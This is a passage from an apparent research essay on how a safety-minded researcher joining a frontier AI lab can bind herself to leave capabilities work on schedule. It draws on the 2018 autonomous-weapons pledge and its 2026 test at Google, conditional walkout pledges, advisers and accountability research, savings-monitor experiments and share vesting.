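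One commenter worried that Brinkman's pledge would bind people's future selves in unhealthy ways, and preferred a public list of people who are currently trying to make AI go well. Joining would hardly count as a promise, since anyone could leave at any time, but whoever kept the list would ask the others once or twice a year whether they were still working on making AI go well.

A third proposal is that people who worry about AI risk pledge never to seek a job at a company developing frontier AI. The argument is that a company that puts capabilities first gives even its safety staff bad incentives, and that people who never join avoid those incentives. If many people signed, they would also learn that their peers were worried enough to turn down jobs. This pledge avoids the problem of delay, because people who never join have no departure to put off. But it rules out Ruth's plan, so it suits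 people who think the harm of such a job outweighs what they would learn from it.

| Pledge | What the signer promises | Who could tell that she broke it | Stated consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| For safety staff at labs | No capabilities work, and only projects that do more good than harm | Close colleagues, if they agree about what counts | None |
| AI Safety Pledge | Some years of safety work, or 10% of income | Anyone who sees her job title and her receipts | The donation |
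| Never joining a frontier lab | Not to seek a job there | Nearly anyone, once she starts work | None |
| Ruth's own | To end capabilities work by 31 January 2029 | Colleagues, and readers if she has to report | None, unless she adds one |

Ruth's pledge would be easier to enforce if it had a second sentence: "On 1 February 2029 I will post here what I am working on." If she posted nothing, readers would know she had broken at least that part of the pledge, without having to investigate her work.

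All of these proposals are new, and there is no published record of how many people have adopted or kept them. When someone suggested that people pledge not to join the labs, another reader asked why anyone should expect them to keep the pledge, and cited a recent case at Google, where several well-known people had made a public promise about weapons.

### The 2018 weapons pledge

Signers of the Future of Life Institute's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Pledge* (2018) promise to "neither participate in nor support" the development, manufacture, trade or use of weapons that select and engage targets without human intervention. The promise applies until there are laws against such weapons. More than 5,200 people and organisations have signed. The Future of Life Institute (2018), a nonprofit, named Google DeepMind and Demis Hassabis, who ran DeepMind, among the signers when it announced the pledge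 that July. The World Economic Forum's *These tech leaders have signed a pledge against killer robots* (2018) also lists Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI research.

In 2018, Google adopted principles that ruled out AI for weapons. It removed that passage in February 2025, citing global competition for leadership in AI, as The Next Web recounts. Hassabis co-wrote the post that announced the change, and later said in an interview that the company's principles had not changed.

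The personal pledges were tested in 2026, when the Pentagon pressed AI companies to let it use their models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused, and the government labelled the company a supply-chain risk. OpenAI and xAI agreed. According to Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026), Google signed on 27 April, while its own researchers were protesting. Most staff learned of the deal from the news.

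The contract says Google's models are "not intended for, and should not be used for" autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance without appropriate human oversight. But Transformer's *Google’s Pentagon deal blindsided its own AI researchers* reports that the contract also denies Google any right to veto lawful government decisions. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI pointed out that "should not" does not legally bind the Pentagon. He added that Google appears to have agreed to remove technical safeguards that get in the way of a lawful purpose.

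Whether this broke the pledge depends on what "support" means. A signer could say that Google sells a general-purpose model and has advised against using it in autonomous weapons. A DeepMind researcher who opposed the deal told Fortune that today's language models are too large and slow to run inside a drone. But Google is supplying the best model it can build to a military that wants such weapons, and has given up the power to refuse. Because the work is classified, outsiders can't see whether anyone uses the model in autonomous weapons, and Google may not be able to either, so a breach of the pledge would be very hard to detect.

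### Who stayed at Google and who left

Alex Turner, a research scientist at DeepMind, spent months trying to prevent the deal. Turner writes in *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit* that he drafted a 25-page proposal with contract terms and ways to oversee them. Hassabis passed it to senior policy staff, who never gave Turner an answer. Turner also had lunch with Dean, hoping he would threaten to resign, since losing him would hurt Google badly. Dean had already publicly broken with Google's silence by signing a court brief supporting Anthropic against the Pentagon. Turner believes Dean never made the threat, because otherwise the contract would contain at least one binding limit. This is a guess, since Google could have refused to make concessions even if Dean had threatened to resign.

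Turner left on 9 June 2026 without another job. He writes that the decision wasn't hard because he couldn't do any more work after the deal. René Mayrhofer, who directed security for Google's Android platform, resigned at about the same time and told colleagues that the contract had made his departure "unavoidable", according to Business Today (2026). People Matters reports that he described himself as a pacifist who had long ago decided not to contribute to offensive military activities. That decision was close to a preset exit condition, and it led to his resignation within about two months. He also had a job to go to, an academic post at a university in Linz, according to his Google Research profile.

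In August, Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026) reported that multiple employees had publicly said they resigned over the deal. In October, the research engineer Sofia Liguori left DeepMind because of its military contracts (Biddle, *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, 2026). EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026) notes that the BBC had found others who had left or were preparing to leave.

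Dean left in August, after 27 years, to start a company with other senior Google researchers. Google is investing in the company, and Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said Dean was leaving on good terms (SiliconANGLE's *Google reveals big shakeup in its AI teams as Jeff Dean leaves* (2026)). Turner then added a note to his account of the affair, saying that Dean had now honoured his pledge but admitting that no public information connected his departure with the contract. Leaving does end Dean's work for a Pentagon supplier, whatever his reasons. But it is not evidence that the pledge influenced him, because people also leave to start companies without having made such a pledge.

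Hassabis stayed, and in August he moved from chief executive of DeepMind to chairman and also became chief scientist at Google's parent company. He has reportedly said that he is comfortable with Google's position because it makes sense to support democratically elected governments in areas such as cybersecurity and biosecurity (TechSpot). A Google spokesperson said that providing access to its commercial models on standard terms is a responsible way to support national security, and repeated the company's view that AI shouldn't be used for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight (Engadget's *Google and the Pentagon sign classified deal*). This condition is narrower than the pledge, whose signers reject delegating the decision to kill to a machine.

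Turner argues that people who signed the pledge and work for Google have three honest options: explain how staying is consistent with it, explain why they no longer stand by it, or quit. He objects to signers who stay and say nothing, because they teach everyone that such promises are safe to ignore, which makes the next one less credible. He also rejects the defence that signers tried their best to stop the deal, since a pledge is supposed to bind even when keeping it requires sacrifice.

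The usual reply is that a senior person can do more good by staying. Hassabis had told his biographer that he once wanted safety guarantees that didn't depend on trust, but came to prefer real trust and influence over decisions. Turner asks what that influence achieved, given that the contract has no binding limits, though he grants that Hassabis may have averted something worse. Even if Hassabis is right about influence, that would be a reason to explain why he stayed and wouldn't justify keeping quiet about the pledge.

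Turner reports a smaller failure outside Google. Stuart Russell, an AI researcher who has campaigned against autonomous weapons for over a decade, agreed onstage at a conference to push his organisation to back AI companies against government coercion, and promised a poll of its members. According to Turner, neither a statement nor the poll ever appeared. The conference audience was sympathetic, but nobody could make the organisation follow through afterwards.

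One case can't show how often pledges work, and nobody has compared signers with other Google employees to see who was more likely to leave. Turner attributes his own resignation to conscience rather than to a signature. The case does show that people can make a famous, public and plainly worded promise, then go months after the event that seemed to call for resignation without resigning or explaining why. Money probably isn't the whole reason they stayed, because Google's most senior researchers could afford to leave and would have found other work easily.

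The weapons pledge had no date, didn't mention resigning, and left signers to judge whether their employer's conduct amounted to "support". Ruth's pledge has a deadline and concerns her own job, so if she stays, she will find it harder to argue that she has kept it. But she is far less prominent than Hassabis or Dean, and reporters won't ask her about it. Much of the executives' profession also shared their promise, whereas many of Ruth's colleagues will think hers was a mistake from the start.

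### Experiments on announcing a commitment

Experiments on pledges have given more encouraging results, though mostly for much easier promises. *Commitment and Behavior Change* (2013), a meta-analysis by Anne Marike Lokhorst and colleagues, covers studies in which people committed to actions such as recycling or saving energy. People who made a commitment changed their behaviour more than people who didn't, both during the study and at later follow-ups. The difference was clearest when the comparison group received no treatment. Many studies combined the commitment with other treatments, such as information or feedback, so it is hard to know how much the promise itself contributed. Lokhorst and colleagues suggest that a commitment may work by making people feel an obligation to themselves.

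A study of Iowa households by Michael Pallak and colleagues fits that suggestion. The researchers asked homeowners to save natural gas and told them that a newspaper would print their names as public-spirited citizens. The homeowners used about 12% less gas in the first month. The researchers then wrote to say that the newspaper wouldn't print the names after all, but savings rose to about 15% over the rest of the winter. Publicity seems to have got people started, and they carried on without it. Ruth might likewise keep a promise that everyone else has forgotten, but she could be offered a promotion to break it, and the households had no comparable reason to use more gas.

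Announcing a goal publicly may even reduce effort if the goal is to become a certain kind of person. In *When Intentions Go Public* (2009), Peter Gollwitzer and colleagues ran four experiments with students who had goals such as becoming a lawyer. The students wrote down how they intended to pursue their goal, such as by making better use of their chances to study. The experimenter read and acknowledged some students' intentions, while others' went unnoticed. In one experiment, law students could then spend up to 45 minutes working on legal cases, and those whose intentions had been acknowledged gave up sooner. In another, students whose intentions had been acknowledged felt closer to already being the professionals they hoped to become.

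The effect appeared only among students who were strongly committed to the identity, which is worrying for people like Ruth. If she announces that she is a future safety researcher learning her trade at a lab, her friends may admire her for it, and she may feel like a safety researcher while she speeds up training runs. The experiments were small and lasted a week at most, so they are weak evidence about a two-year plan. They also tested acknowledgement by a stranger who would never check on the students again.

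Other studies have found that an audience helps when people announce a measurable target. In *An Empirical Examination of the Antecedents of Commitment to Difficult Goals*, Hollenbeck, Williams and Klein (1989) had 190 students aim for higher grades and found that those with public goals were more committed to them. In *When Goals Are Known* (2020), Howard Klein and colleagues found that people were more committed to a goal, and did better at it, after telling someone they considered higher in status than themselves. Telling someone of lower status did not help. These findings suggest that Ruth should announce a date and an action rather than an ambition, and make sure somebody whose judgement she cares about reads the announcement.

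The best long-running comparison is Giving What We Can, an organisation whose members publicly pledge at least 10% of their income to effective charities, normally until they retire. More than 10,000 people have taken the pledge, which isn't legally binding and allows members to resign. In its 2020 to 2022 evaluation, Giving What We Can found that the share of members who record any donations falls over time. But average recorded giving per member did not clearly fall, because those who kept recording gave more as they got older and richer.

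This is a good result for a charity, which can make up for a lapsed member with a more generous one, but it is less reassuring about any particular promise. If Ruth stays, someone else's unusually early departure won't make up for it. Some members who stop recording donations may still be giving, while many of those who continue would have given without a pledge. Giving 10% lets people keep their jobs and their friends, and a member who misses one year can catch up in the next. If a noticeable share of people abandon that promise, we should expect a larger share to abandon a promise to resign.

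### A pledge that waits for other people

Leaving is hard partly because people do it alone. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, the May 2026 proposal for a temporary stoppage, addresses this with a *conditional pledge*, a promise that takes effect only when enough other people have made it. Each signer agrees to stop work on advancing AI for at least *K* months if at least *N* employees of every frontier lab sign. The labs provisionally listed are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek. Signers could take holiday or unpaid leave, walk out against company policy, or come to work and refuse everything except safety projects.

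The organisers would first survey researchers to find out which values of *N* and *K* they would accept. They would then collect signatures on a secure website, with real names and proof of employment, but keep the names secret unless the pledge took effect. Until then the site would show only a tally for each lab, with the labs unnamed. The pledge is partly modelled on biologists' decision to stop working towards mirror life, organisms built from mirror-image versions of natural molecules. Those biologists gave up a line of research they had pioneered, but no large companies depended on it.

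The effect on the cost of leaving could be large. In the earlier example, leaving cost Ruth 20 units, and she would go at once if the cost fell to 16. Suppose that 12 of the 20 are social: letting down her team, losing friends, and being the only person to imply that the others are doing something wrong. If a fraction *f* of the colleagues she cares about leave with her, and the social cost falls in proportion, the total is

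20 − 12*f*.

This reaches 16 when *f* is one third, so she doesn't need most of the team to leave. The threshold would also set one starting date for everybody, so she would stand out if she missed it, whereas usually the person who leaves stands out.

Before the threshold is reached, though, the pledge does very little to bind her. Her name is secret, so her reputation isn't at stake, and she gives up little by signing if she doubts the pledge will ever take effect. Because the site disguises the labs, she can't tell from a tally of 98 whether those people sit near her or work for a rival. Secrecy makes signing safe, but it also prevents most of the common knowledge that would make it easier to speak up at work.

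Requiring *N* signers at every lab makes the threshold hard to reach. If each of the seven labs had an independent 80% chance of reaching *N*, the pledge would take effect only 21% of the time. Chinese researchers may face more government scrutiny and worse consequences for collective action, according to the proposal, which leaves open whether a version without them would be worthwhile. With the five remaining labs, the chance would rise to 33%, but Western signers might then worry that they were letting Chinese companies catch up. One commenter estimated that less trustworthy labs were only two to five months behind the leaders. If so, a year's stoppage would achieve little unless staff at those labs joined too.

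Verification is unsolved. The organisers would have to confirm where people work without alerting their employers, and the proposal concedes that there is probably no risk-free way to authenticate a work email address. More than 500 verified employees of Google and OpenAI signed an open letter in February 2026, according to a post reproduced in IBTimes UK's *Google Brushes Off Staff Revolt Over 'Proudly' Signing Trump Pentagon AI Deal*, so checking several hundred people is feasible. But that letter urged their chief executives to act and did not commit the signers to stopping work. The more a list threatens a lab, the more the lab will want to know who is on it. It would also be hard to verify afterwards that a signer who came to the office was working only on safety.

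*Visas* would make the same promise much riskier for some signers. The proposal cites an estimate that about two thirds of top AI researchers in the United States studied elsewhere. Some are now citizens or permanent residents, but a person on an H-1B work visa who loses her job has 60 days to find a new sponsor. She could take approved leave or keep working at the lab on safety, but if the lab dismissed her for refusing her assigned tasks, she might have to leave the country. A fund could replace her salary, but she would still need a visa, so a second employer that had already agreed to sponsor her would help more.

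Retaliation is a realistic fear. Google fired 50 employees after protests in 2024 over a contract with the Israeli government, according to Built In's *Google Is Deepening Its AI Ties With the Pentagon*. Google also became less willing to give in to employees after an earlier revolt. In 2018, more than 4,600 employees signed a petition against Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon, and at least 13 resigned. Google did not renew that contract. In 2026, an open letter against the classified deal gathered around a thousand signatures, but Google told staff that it "proudly" works with the military.

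In an interview for *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026), a former employee who had resigned over Maven gave some reasons for the difference: Google had closed many of the internal mailing lists staff had used to organise, layoffs had weakened their position, and companies hoped that AI might replace engineers. The last reason bears directly on a stoppage by AI researchers. When a commenter suggested that progress might depend more on computing power than on people, the proposal's reply was that labs still need their researchers, but that a walkout may not matter for much longer.

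Even if enough people sign, a lab can pay some of them to stay. While planning his campaign, Turner considered asking several senior DeepMind employees to tell Pichai that they would quit if Google signed. He expected Pichai to break up the group by offering its most senior members retention bonuses of perhaps $15 million each. Once a few had accepted, the others would doubt that anyone else was serious and conclude that leaving by themselves would change nothing. This is why Turner relied so heavily on Dean, whose departure he thought would be enough on its own.

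Secret names give some protection against this, because the lab doesn't know whom to pay. But it can see the tallies rising and offer everyone a bonus for staying through the next year. The proposal would also probably let people withdraw if their circumstances changed. If a lab's threshold is 100 and 105 people have signed, six withdrawals are enough to keep the pledge from taking effect, and people will be most tempted to withdraw when the count is close and they may soon have to quit. The organisers could require a clear margin above the threshold and make withdrawals take effect only after two months. They would also have to say that once the pledge has taken effect, one person backing out doesn't release the others.

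Employees in Britain have tried a collective route that relies less on secrecy. In May 2026, workers at DeepMind's London office asked Google to recognise two unions, which would represent about 1,000 staff (Nolan, 2026, *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts*). Their demands included an individual right to refuse projects on moral grounds, and they planned to strike by stopping research on core products. In a vote of one union's members at DeepMind, 98% supported the bid, but Google replied that employees in general had not voted. A right to refuse would help someone keep the OpenAI researcher's pledge, because her manager couldn't simply assign her to capabilities work. It would also let Ruth stop such work without leaving her employer.

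The conditional pledge is meant to slow the whole field for a few months, and it would help Ruth's own plan less. When the stoppage ended, she would return to the training team by default unless she had found another job by then. The pledge could also keep her waiting for years if she decides that leaving makes sense only when others do and the tally at one lab stays at 27. She can sign it and still keep January 2029 as a date that depends on nobody else.

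## Advisers who can hold one to the plan

Nothing happens if Ruth stops rereading her exit conditions on her own, but an adviser could notice and ask her why. An adviser also brings a second judgement that two years at the lab haven't changed, and Ruth can give that person the power to refuse if she asks to be released from the plan. 80,000 Hours tells people at AI companies to keep friends outside, and the OpenAI researcher's pledge includes staying in touch with outside critics, but neither gives those people a specific role.

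If Ruth is only procrastinating, a small penalty for staying is enough. An adviser she respects can provide one by asking her, on the last day of each month she stays past her planned leaving date, to explain why she hasn't left. The conversation has to come soon, because in January she expects to be gone by April and won't worry about a meeting then. It also won't achieve much if she no longer wants to leave.

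### Parfit's nineteenth-century Russian

The philosopher Derek Parfit described an adviser with much more power in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A young Russian will inherit large estates in several years. He is a socialist and means to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. He therefore signs a legal document that will give the land away automatically, and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He asks her to promise that she will refuse, even if he later changes his mind. He tells her that his ideals are essential to him, and that if he loses them, she should think that he has ceased to exist and that the man asking is only his corrupted later self. In middle age, he asks for her consent to revoke the document.

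Normally, a person who has received a promise can release whoever made it. If Ruth promises to drive a friend to the airport, the friend can tell her not to bother. Parfit suggests that the Russian's wife may reasonably think her middle-aged husband can't release her, because she made her promise to the young man, who is no longer there to do so. In his view, what matters in a person's survival is psychological connection, such as lasting memories, intentions and character, and this can weaken over a lifetime. When it is weak enough, we can sensibly speak of an earlier and a later self.

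This argument is less persuasive in Ruth's case. After two years she will still have most of her memories, plans and character, so by Parfit's standard she is probably still the person her friends made their promises to. If she wants them to keep those promises even if she later objects, she should tell them so at the start, and for how long.

The wife's power depends on the document. Without it, she could only have told her husband she disapproved. Her promise is also very rigid. If he had learned that the peasants would lose the land to moneylenders within a year, she would still have had to refuse him and then go on living with him.

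### Asking, hearing reasons and giving consent

The least demanding kind of adviser only asks whether the person is following the plan. Ruth's old supervisor could call her on agreed dates, ask whether she has applied for any safety jobs, and write down the answer. The safety researcher who promised friends that he would give away his extra pay has set up this kind of arrangement by inviting people to question him, although nobody has to do so.

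Ruth could also appoint an adviser and agree not to move her date or drop an exit condition until she had sent this person a written case and talked it through. She would still be free to decide as she liked. The process would give her a chance to notice a bad argument, and the adviser could show her what she wrote in 2027.

An adviser whose consent Ruth needs can stop her only in matters the adviser controls. No friend can make her resign, and a court is very unlikely to order her out of a job because she once promised to leave it. But a friend can refuse to return money she has handed over, or send her manager the resignation letter she signed in advance.

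How much power Ruth should give an adviser depends on what she expects to go wrong. If she thinks she will only put things off, she needs someone to ask whether she has followed the plan. If she thinks she may talk herself into staying, she needs someone to hear her reasons, and perhaps someone who can veto a decision to stay. A veto does the most damage if the plan turns out to be a mistake.

### Savings monitors in Indian villages

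The best evidence that an observer changes what people do comes from rural India. For *Social Networks, Reputation, and Commitment*, Breza and Chandrasekhar (2019) helped about 1,300 people in 60 villages set a six-month savings goal and open an account. Surveyors visited every saver every two weeks, checked the passbook and reminded them of the goal. For some savers, the surveyors also showed the balance to a *monitor*, another villager. The monitor had no control over the money, and savers could withdraw it at any time.

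In the 30 villages where the researchers assigned monitors at random, people with a monitor had saved 36% more by the end than those without one, counting all their accounts and cash at home. The estimate is imprecise, with a 90% confidence interval from about 5% to 76%. Everyone received fortnightly reminders, so the increase reflects what the monitor added. Having a monitor raised the share of savers who reached their goal from about 7% to roughly 14%, so most still fell short.

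Savers' desire to earn bonuses for their monitors seems to have mattered little. Monitors received a small bonus if their saver reached half the goal and a larger one if the saver reached all of it, but savers with monitors were no more likely than those without to stop just past the halfway mark.

Breza and Chandrasekhar also knew who visited, advised, lent to and prayed with whom in each village, so they could test whether it mattered who the monitor was. They call a monitor *central* if she has many connections, direct or indirect, to other villagers. Raising the monitor's centrality by one standard deviation increased savings by about 17%. Savers whose monitor was a friend of a friend also saved about 20% more than those whose monitor was one step further away.

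The researchers attribute this to reputation. A central monitor can tell more people how the saver is doing, and a close one can tell people whom the saver will meet again. In the experiment, 63% of monitors told others about the saver's progress. Fifteen months after it ended, villagers were more likely to have revised their opinion of a saver to match her results if her monitor had been central. When the researchers described the scheme to people in other villages, most said they would rather give a supervisor's job to someone who had saved a lot.

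AI safety resembles a village in that it is small and many of the people who hire and fund researchers know one another. If they trust Ruth's adviser, the adviser can affect her prospects by answering honestly when someone asks whether she left on time. But Breza and Chandrasekhar doubt that reputation would work as strongly in cities, where people have alternatives beyond their own networks. Ruth will have an excellent alternative in the lab, where few people will think less of her for staying.

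In the other 30 villages, savers chose their own monitors. They saved about 30% more than unmonitored people in the villages with random assignment, but no more than unmonitored people in their own villages. The researchers suspect that choosing monitors got the whole village talking about saving, which led unmonitored people to save more too. Their model also predicts that people who expect to fail will prefer monitors with few connections. Ruth should question her motives if her favourite candidate is someone nobody in AI safety has met.

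### Savings buddies and text messages in Chile

*Saving more in groups* (Kast, Meier and Pomeranz, 2018), which reports an experiment in Chile, is less encouraging about advisers. The experiment involved 2,687 small-business owners who met regularly in groups to repay their loans. All of them could open a savings account. In some groups, members could also announce a weekly savings goal, show their deposit slips at meetings and earn stickers for meeting it. People in these groups made 3.7 times as many deposits as people offered only the account, and their average balance was almost twice as high. Raising the interest rate from 0.3% to 5% made no difference for most people. But even in the groups with goals, more than half of those who opened an account never deposited more than the opening minimum.

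A year later, the researchers ran a second experiment with 871 of the account holders to find out what had made the groups work. Some chose a "Savings Buddy", and every week both people received a text message saying whether the saver had made her deposit. Others had no buddy and received a message about their own deposit and the share of similar people who had made one. Both kinds of message roughly tripled the number of deposits over three months, and having a buddy made no detectable difference. The researchers roughly estimated that the messages achieved at least three quarters of the effect of the group meetings.

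The savers' most common reason for choosing a buddy, given by 31%, was that the person was strict, while only 5% wanted someone relaxed. News about other savers is an unlikely cause, because on average only 6% of them had made a deposit that week. Regular feedback is the most likely explanation, though no group received plain reminders for comparison.

Text message reminders don't always help people save. *Nudging Youth to Develop Savings Habits* (Saavedra, 2016) found that monthly reminders raised young Colombians' balances by 28%. But *When the message hurts* (Andrieş and Walker, 2022) found no benefit in Romania. People there who had set savings goals saved less if they received messages, especially if their goals were high. The researchers suggest that the messages drew attention to how unrealistic those goals were. If Ruth's adviser keeps asking about a prestigious research post that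 she has little chance of getting, she may give up on leaving.

A second person helped in India but not in Chile, possibly because 58% of the Chilean buddies were the saver's partner or child, who had less reason to gossip about her and whose good opinion she was unlikely to lose. The comparison in Chile was also too imprecise to rule out a modest benefit.

An adviser whose opinion matters to Ruth's work is more likely to hold her to the plan than a text message, though nobody has tested either on a resignation. In the stop-loss experiment, investors who only received reminders kept their losing assets. Reminders also suit saving better than resigning, because a saver who misses one deposit can make another the following week, whereas leaving a job is a single large step. Ruth should still put reminders in her calendar, since they're free.

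### When giving reasons helps

An adviser who demands reasons may hear only excuses. Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, reviewed research on *accountability*, the expectation that one may have to justify one's views or actions to others. They concluded that it makes people think more self-critically only under special conditions. People must know they will be accountable before they form an opinion, and must not know the audience's views. The audience should be well informed, have a legitimate reason to ask, and care about accuracy and about the reasoning behind a decision more than its outcome.

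Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989), in *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, tested part of this by asking 325 people for their opinions on four political issues, including capital punishment and a freeze on nuclear weapons. Some participants believed their answers were anonymous. Others expected to defend them to a liberal, a conservative, or somebody whose views they didn't know. Participants wrote down their thoughts either before or after stating their opinions.

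People who knew the listener's politics shifted their own opinions towards the listener's. Those who didn't know weighed more sides of the issue and tried to anticipate objections, provided they wrote down their thoughts before committing to an opinion. Once people had committed to an opinion, accountability mostly led them to think of reasons why they were right, which Tetlock and his co-authors call *defensive bolstering*. They also cite an experiment by Fox and Staw in which people were most likely to put more resources into a failing policy if their jobs were insecure and they had to answer to a sceptical board.

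Most research on accountability uses short tasks with little at stake. *Lessons from five decades of experimental and behavioral research on accountability* (2019) reviews 266 experiments, in which the most common effect of accountability was that people took longer to decide. There is also some evidence from professionals. Accountable Governance, a research project at Utrecht University, reports that regulators who felt accountable remembered information more accurately and didn't give too much weight to what they had read last.

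These findings suggest that the right adviser depends on the problem. If Ruth is only putting off her departure, an adviser who openly wants her to go will help, because she will tend to move towards that view. But this may be what Tetlock, in an interview published by Government Executive (2017), called an "elastic-band" shift, in which people snap back once the audience has gone. Ruth might agree with her adviser on Saturday and feel differently at work on Monday, so she should write an application or a notice letter before the meeting ends.

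If she is wondering whether the plan is still right, an adviser whose answer she already knows is much less useful, because she may agree out of politeness or come with a prepared argument for staying. She should talk to someone who could be persuaded either way and who will hear her reasons before giving an opinion. They also need to talk before she commits herself. In October 2028 she may still be undecided, but by February 2029 she may have told her manager she is staying, and she will then want to defend that choice.

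### Who should serve, and how the arrangement fails

Colleagues at the lab are the easiest people to ask for advice, but usually the wrong ones. According to *Do the Right Thing* (Brown, 1999), accountable managers don't always emphasise the most accurate information, and may prefer whatever is acceptable to the people they feel they answer to. Ruth answers to her team, and a colleague who advised her would answer to the same team. He might also find it awkward to say that she should leave while he stayed.

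Money can create the same problem outside the lab. A professor may depend on the company for research grants, and the director of a safety charity may hope for donations from its staff. A partner who lives partly on Ruth's salary would also lose money if she left, just as the Russian's wife would lose the estates by keeping her promise. Ruth could ask each candidate what they would lose if she left. Someone who would lose only a little can still call her and ask questions, but shouldn't have a veto.

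*Confidentiality* is harder to solve. The Indian monitors saw figures from a stamped passbook, but Ruth's adviser will mostly hear what she is willing and allowed to disclose. It helps to ask for things she can show, such as job applications. A former lab researcher would also know which subjects to raise without hearing any secrets. The adviser can also ask, "If I knew everything you know, would I tell you to leave?" Ruth can answer that without disclosing confidential facts, and to mislead the adviser she would have to lie knowingly.

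Contact may lapse. In Chile, the text messages kept working for as long as they arrived, but the benefit disappeared once they stopped. Deposits in the savings groups fell off over the year. Kast and colleagues suggest that the difference arose because the messages came unless people opted out, whereas group members had to turn up each time. Ruth's adviser should therefore start every conversation, on dates already in both their calendars. Two advisers are safer than one, since people move abroad, have children or take jobs at labs themselves.

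Outsiders can also cut these ties by being hostile. After overhearing someone at a party tease a friend about working at a large AI lab, Eevee🔹 (2023) wrote *Please don't criticize EAs who "sell out" to OpenAI and Anthropic*, which asked effective altruists not to criticise people for taking safety jobs at such labs unless those people wanted feedback. Eevee🔹 remarked that people tend to take advice only from those they trust. Oliver Habryka disagreed, writing that he would respect people less for working on cutting-edge capabilities, and that those without a very good reason for doing so shouldn't get the trust and support that come with community membership. But he also wanted critics to talk honestly with them and avoid being nasty. Another commenter, levin, added that keeping quiet denies people the chance to learn that others think their work is harmful.

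Both sides have a point, but the timing of the penalty matters for a plan like Ruth's. Suppose her standing among safety researchers is worth 10 units to her. If they withdraw all of it on the day she joins the lab, she has no standing left to lose by staying past January 2029. If they tell her that they dislike the job but will judge her by whether she leaves on time, she still has 10 units to lose, far more than the 0.8 she seems to gain from a month's delay. An immediate penalty might have stopped her from taking the job, as Habryka would prefer. But once she has taken it, the penalty removes a reason to leave and makes her colleagues at the lab more important to her.

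### A mandate for Ruth

Ruth could choose her old supervisor, who wants her to leave, and a former lab researcher who is undecided about such plans. Before she starts, she checks that neither depends on the lab's money and sends them this letter:

> I plan to end my capabilities work by 31 January 2029. Please meet me on the dates below, and ring me if I forget. You may tell anyone who asks whether I kept to the date, but please keep everything else to yourselves. I won't move the date or change an exit condition until I have sent you my reasons in writing and we have talked about them. Please hear me out before you tell me what you think. You have my signed letter of resignation. Send it to my manager on 8 January 2029 unless you have both agreed to a later date. You may agree to only one delay, of at most three months, and only if I am ill, if I would lose my visa, or if I show you new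 evidence that would convince a stranger. "The team needs me" is not a reason. If I cancel two meetings in a row, assume that I am avoiding you and come to see me. This arrangement ends when I stop capabilities work, or on 31 January 2030 if I still haven't.

| Meeting | Questions |
|---|---|
| 10 April and 9 October 2027 | What have you learned that a safety group could use? Which people outside the lab have you talked to this month? |
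| 10 July 2027 and 8 January 2028 | How likely do you think a catastrophe is? Would your leaving do any good? What has changed since your last answers? |
| 8 April 2028 | Which safety jobs have you applied for? Can you show us the applications? |
| 8 July 2028 | If you already worked at a safety group, would you leave it for the job you have now? |
| 7 October 2028 | What could your manager offer that would make you stay? Has anyone offered it? |
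| 6 January 2029 | Have you given notice? If not, is there any reason we shouldn't send the letter on Monday? |
| The last day of each month from January 2029, if she is still on the training team | Why are you still there? |

At the July and January meetings, her advisers let her answer before they show her what she said last time. Otherwise she might repeat her old estimate to seem consistent.

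The mandate requires eight meetings in two years, which a busy person might reasonably accept. Its weakest part is the letter, because Ruth can tell her manager to ignore it, and her advisers can then do little except tell people that she broke her word. If she wants their refusal to have worse consequences for her than that, she has to let them hold something she would hate to lose.

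## Pay, forfeits and service contracts

Ruth's advisers can refuse to delay her resignation letter, but her lab will pay her well for every month she stays. She can weaken that incentive by giving the extra pay away. She can also put up money that she forfeits if she stays, or take money now in return for doing safety work later.

### How vesting rewards another year

Labs pay researchers partly in shares that *vest*, meaning that employees come to own them on a schedule by staying. Anthropic's average compensation cost was $106,920 per employee per month, or about $1.3 million a year (Kabir 2026, *Anthropic’s employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter*). OpenAI's British company spent £258 million on an average of 110 staff in 2025 (Ingham 2026, *Staff at OpenAI's UK arm cost £2.3m each on average in 2025*). About two thirds of that was shares, based on figures in LADbible's *OpenAI London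 employees get an average of £2.3m per person each year* (2026). These averages include senior staff, and the accounting cost of a share award differs from what an employee takes home, so a junior researcher may get much less.

Suppose Ruth joins in January 2027 on a salary of $400,000 a year. She also receives shares, worth $3.2 million when she joins, that vest over four years. Under the traditional start-up schedule, she would own none of them until the end of her first year, when a quarter would vest at once. Carta's *OpenAI Eliminates the 1-Year Vesting Cliff for Employees* describes this *cliff* as a retention tool that technology start-ups have used for decades. After the cliff, Ruth gets another sixteenth of the grant, worth $200,000, every three months.

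| If she leaves in | Shares she keeps | Shares she gives up | Given up if the price has doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2027 | 0 | $3.2m | $6.4m |
| January 2028, after the cliff | $0.8m | $2.4m | $4.8m |
| January 2029 | $1.6m | $1.6m | $3.2m |
| January 2030 | $2.4m | $0.8m | $1.6m |
| January 2031 | $3.2m | 0 | 0 |

The schedule is hardest on someone who wants to leave in December 2027, since one more month of work would bring her $800,000. Competition for staff has weakened the cliff. OpenAI cut its cliff from 12 months to six in April 2025 and later abolished it (Fortune, 2025). The company wanted new employees to take risks without fear of being dismissed before they owned any shares, but the change also means that they forfeit less if they leave early.

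If Ruth left in January 2029, she would still give up $1.6 million of unvested shares, or more if the lab's share price had risen. If the price had doubled, the unvested half of her grant would be worth as much as the whole grant was when she joined. Many technology companies also make new grants every year. If Ruth received another $1.6 million of shares in January 2028, also vesting over four years, she would give up $2.8 million by leaving in January 2029. With a new grant every January, she could never leave without losing unvested shares.

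She can at least avoid leaving a few days before an instalment of her shares vests. Her leaving date of 31 January 2029 works well if an instalment vests in mid-January, but one due on 15 February would give her a strong reason to stay a little longer. She should also find out whether the lab can end her employment as soon as she gives notice on 8 January, because she could then lose the mid-January instalment.

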